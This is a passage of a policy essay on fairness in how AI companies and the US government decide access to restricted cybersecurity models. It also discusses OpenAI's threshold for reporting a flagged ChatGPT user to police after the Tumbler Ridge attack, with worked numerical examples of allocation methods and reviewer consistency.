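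Anthropic's documents suggest that the truth lies between these accounts. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described the expansion of Glasswing as a collaboration with the government. Under the rules in force in early December, Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the government, but it mentions no such review for the two lower tiers, which include its newest restricted model, Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's guide to Daybreak mentions no government role.

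The companies therefore appear to decide most applications, while the government takes part in the most sensitive ones and can cut off access for everyone. It is hard to be more precise because the government had not published its framework for new models by mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered.

The White House's claim that participation is voluntary also needs some caution. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, a senior official on Trump's AI task force, said the government would probably use export controls again against a company that doesn't "cooperate". The Cato Institute generally opposes regulation, but its narrow point here is that no statute or set of rules limits when officials may do this. A company therefore has good reason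 to treat their requests as orders.

The federal centre that tests AI models could provide independent technical evidence for these decisions. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to the White House. The centre has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent director, and it has stopped publishing its research. Closer ties to the White House might bring it more money and influence, but they also make it harder for an excluded organisation to tell whether the government acted on a test result or a political preference.

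### Fifty places for 200 applicants

Suppose a developer has 50 places in a programme that helps organisations fix flaws in their software before attackers find them. Of the 200 eligible applicants, 60 are large customers of the developer.

If staff rank the applicants by revenue, large customers take all 50 places and the other 140 applicants get none. If staff draw lots, each applicant has a one-in-four chance, so large customers get 60 × 0.25 = 15 places on average, and between 10 and 20 in about 95% of draws.

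A third method is to rank by defensive need. Suppose 40 of the applicants maintain software whose failure could harm more than a million people, and 18 of those are large customers. Staff admit all 40, then draw lots among the other 160 applicants for the last ten places. Large customers make up 42 of those 160, so they win another 2.6 places on average, for a total of about 21.

| Method | Places for large customers | Reason the developer could publish |
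|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 50 | These customers pay the most |
| Lottery | 15 on average | Every eligible applicant had the same chance |
| Defensive need, then lottery | About 21 on average | A failure of their software could harm over a million people; lots decided the remaining places |

Large customers do better under the need ranking than in the lottery because they more often run software that many people depend on, so their success alone is weak evidence of bias. CNBC reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes often included major enterprise customers, but either a fair or an unfair method could produce that result.

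The result also depends on how staff measure need. A bank might serve 50 million people but already employ hundreds of security engineers, so access to the model reduces the yearly chance of a disastrous attack only from 2% to 1.9%. That protects 50 million × 0.1% = 50,000 people on average. A charity might have two volunteers maintaining a small program that ten million people depend on. If access reduces its risk from 5% to 3%, that protects 10 million × 2% = 200,000 people on average. The charity should come first, although an attack on the bank would affect five times as many people.

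Anthropic's published figure of 100 million people, like the bank's 50 million, measures the size of a possible disaster rather than how much difference the model would make. Staff can only guess at that difference, and applicants have an incentive to exaggerate it, so a developer might reasonably prefer the cruder measure. The developer could correct for some of the error by reserving places for organisations with few security staff.

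If the developer published the first reason in the table, it would be admitting that a programme to protect the public was really a reward for spending. Immanuel Kant proposed a test of this kind in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), where he held that a principle of action affecting other people's rights is unjust if it can't survive being made public. The test applies to the principle, not to every detail. A developer shouldn't publish that a certain hospital has an unrepaired flaw, since attackers would read it too. It can publish the rule, tell the hospital its score privately, and let an outside reviewer see the rest.

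Outsiders could check some of these claims if developers published the numbers of applicants and winners. If a developer said it had drawn lots but large customers held 25 or more of the 50 places, a fair draw would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of producing that result. A ranking by need is harder to check, because someone independent would have to rescore a sample of the applications without knowing how much each applicant spends.

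### The account that OpenAI didn't report

Individual users usually don't apply for anything and may never know that staff are making a decision about them. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenes of gun violence over several days. OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police. In February 2026, the same person carried out an attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that killed eight people and injured 27, according to The Standard.

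After the automated flag, human reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to contact the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that, based on what OpenAI could see at the time, it had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that would have met its threshold. The Standard quotes a slightly different wording from an earlier company statement, a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". A credible plan with no date might satisfy the second wording but not the first.

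It is also unclear who made the decision. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities, and that some of them took the messages as a sign of real violence. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* says management then decided against it, while Fortune (2026) says the group of employees did. O'Leary wrote only that OpenAI had decided. The company needs a way for staff to appeal if managers overruled worried employees, or a clearer threshold for reporting if the employees failed to agree and cautiously chose not to report.

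The attack makes the messages look more alarming than they may have at the time. People also write about shootings in novels and games, and a report to the police can bring armed officers to the home of someone who has done nothing wrong. The decision may have been reasonable under the threshold OpenAI then used, but it was impartial only if reviewers would have treated another user with similar messages the same way.

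OpenAI has since changed the threshold. O'Leary wrote that experts in mental health and behaviour now help assess difficult cases, and that reviewers may refer a user who hasn't mentioned a target, a method or a time. Under the new criteria, the company would have reported the account. It also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and, because the attacker had opened a second account, better detection of banned users who return.

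OpenAI had begun to revise the criteria several months before the letter. O'Leary doesn't mention whether staff went back over accounts banned under the old criteria. If they didn't, two users who wrote the same things could be treated differently because one wrote earlier. Checking every old case would take time and expose more private messages, but staff could start with the cases reviewers had disagreed about.

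In April 2026, Altman apologised to the town. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". He had already asked for a national threshold for when AI companies must report a user. A national rule would let Parliament decide how to balance privacy and safety, and would apply the same standard to users of different chatbots.

O'Leary's letter cites no study of how consistently OpenAI's reviewers apply the threshold. Researchers have measured this kind of consistency in other fields. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, compared asylum decisions in the United States. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. The judges applied the same law, and differences between their cases are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

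An AI company could run a more direct test by giving the same flagged accounts to two reviewers who don't see each other's answers. Suppose they read 1,000 accounts and each would refer 50 to the police, but only 20 accounts are on both lists. They agree on 94% of the accounts, mostly because there are 920 that neither would refer. Of the 80 that at least one reviewer would refer, they agree on only a quarter. The company could then repeat the test with users' names, languages and locations hidden. If the referrals changed, reviewers had probably been influenced by facts irrelevant to the danger.
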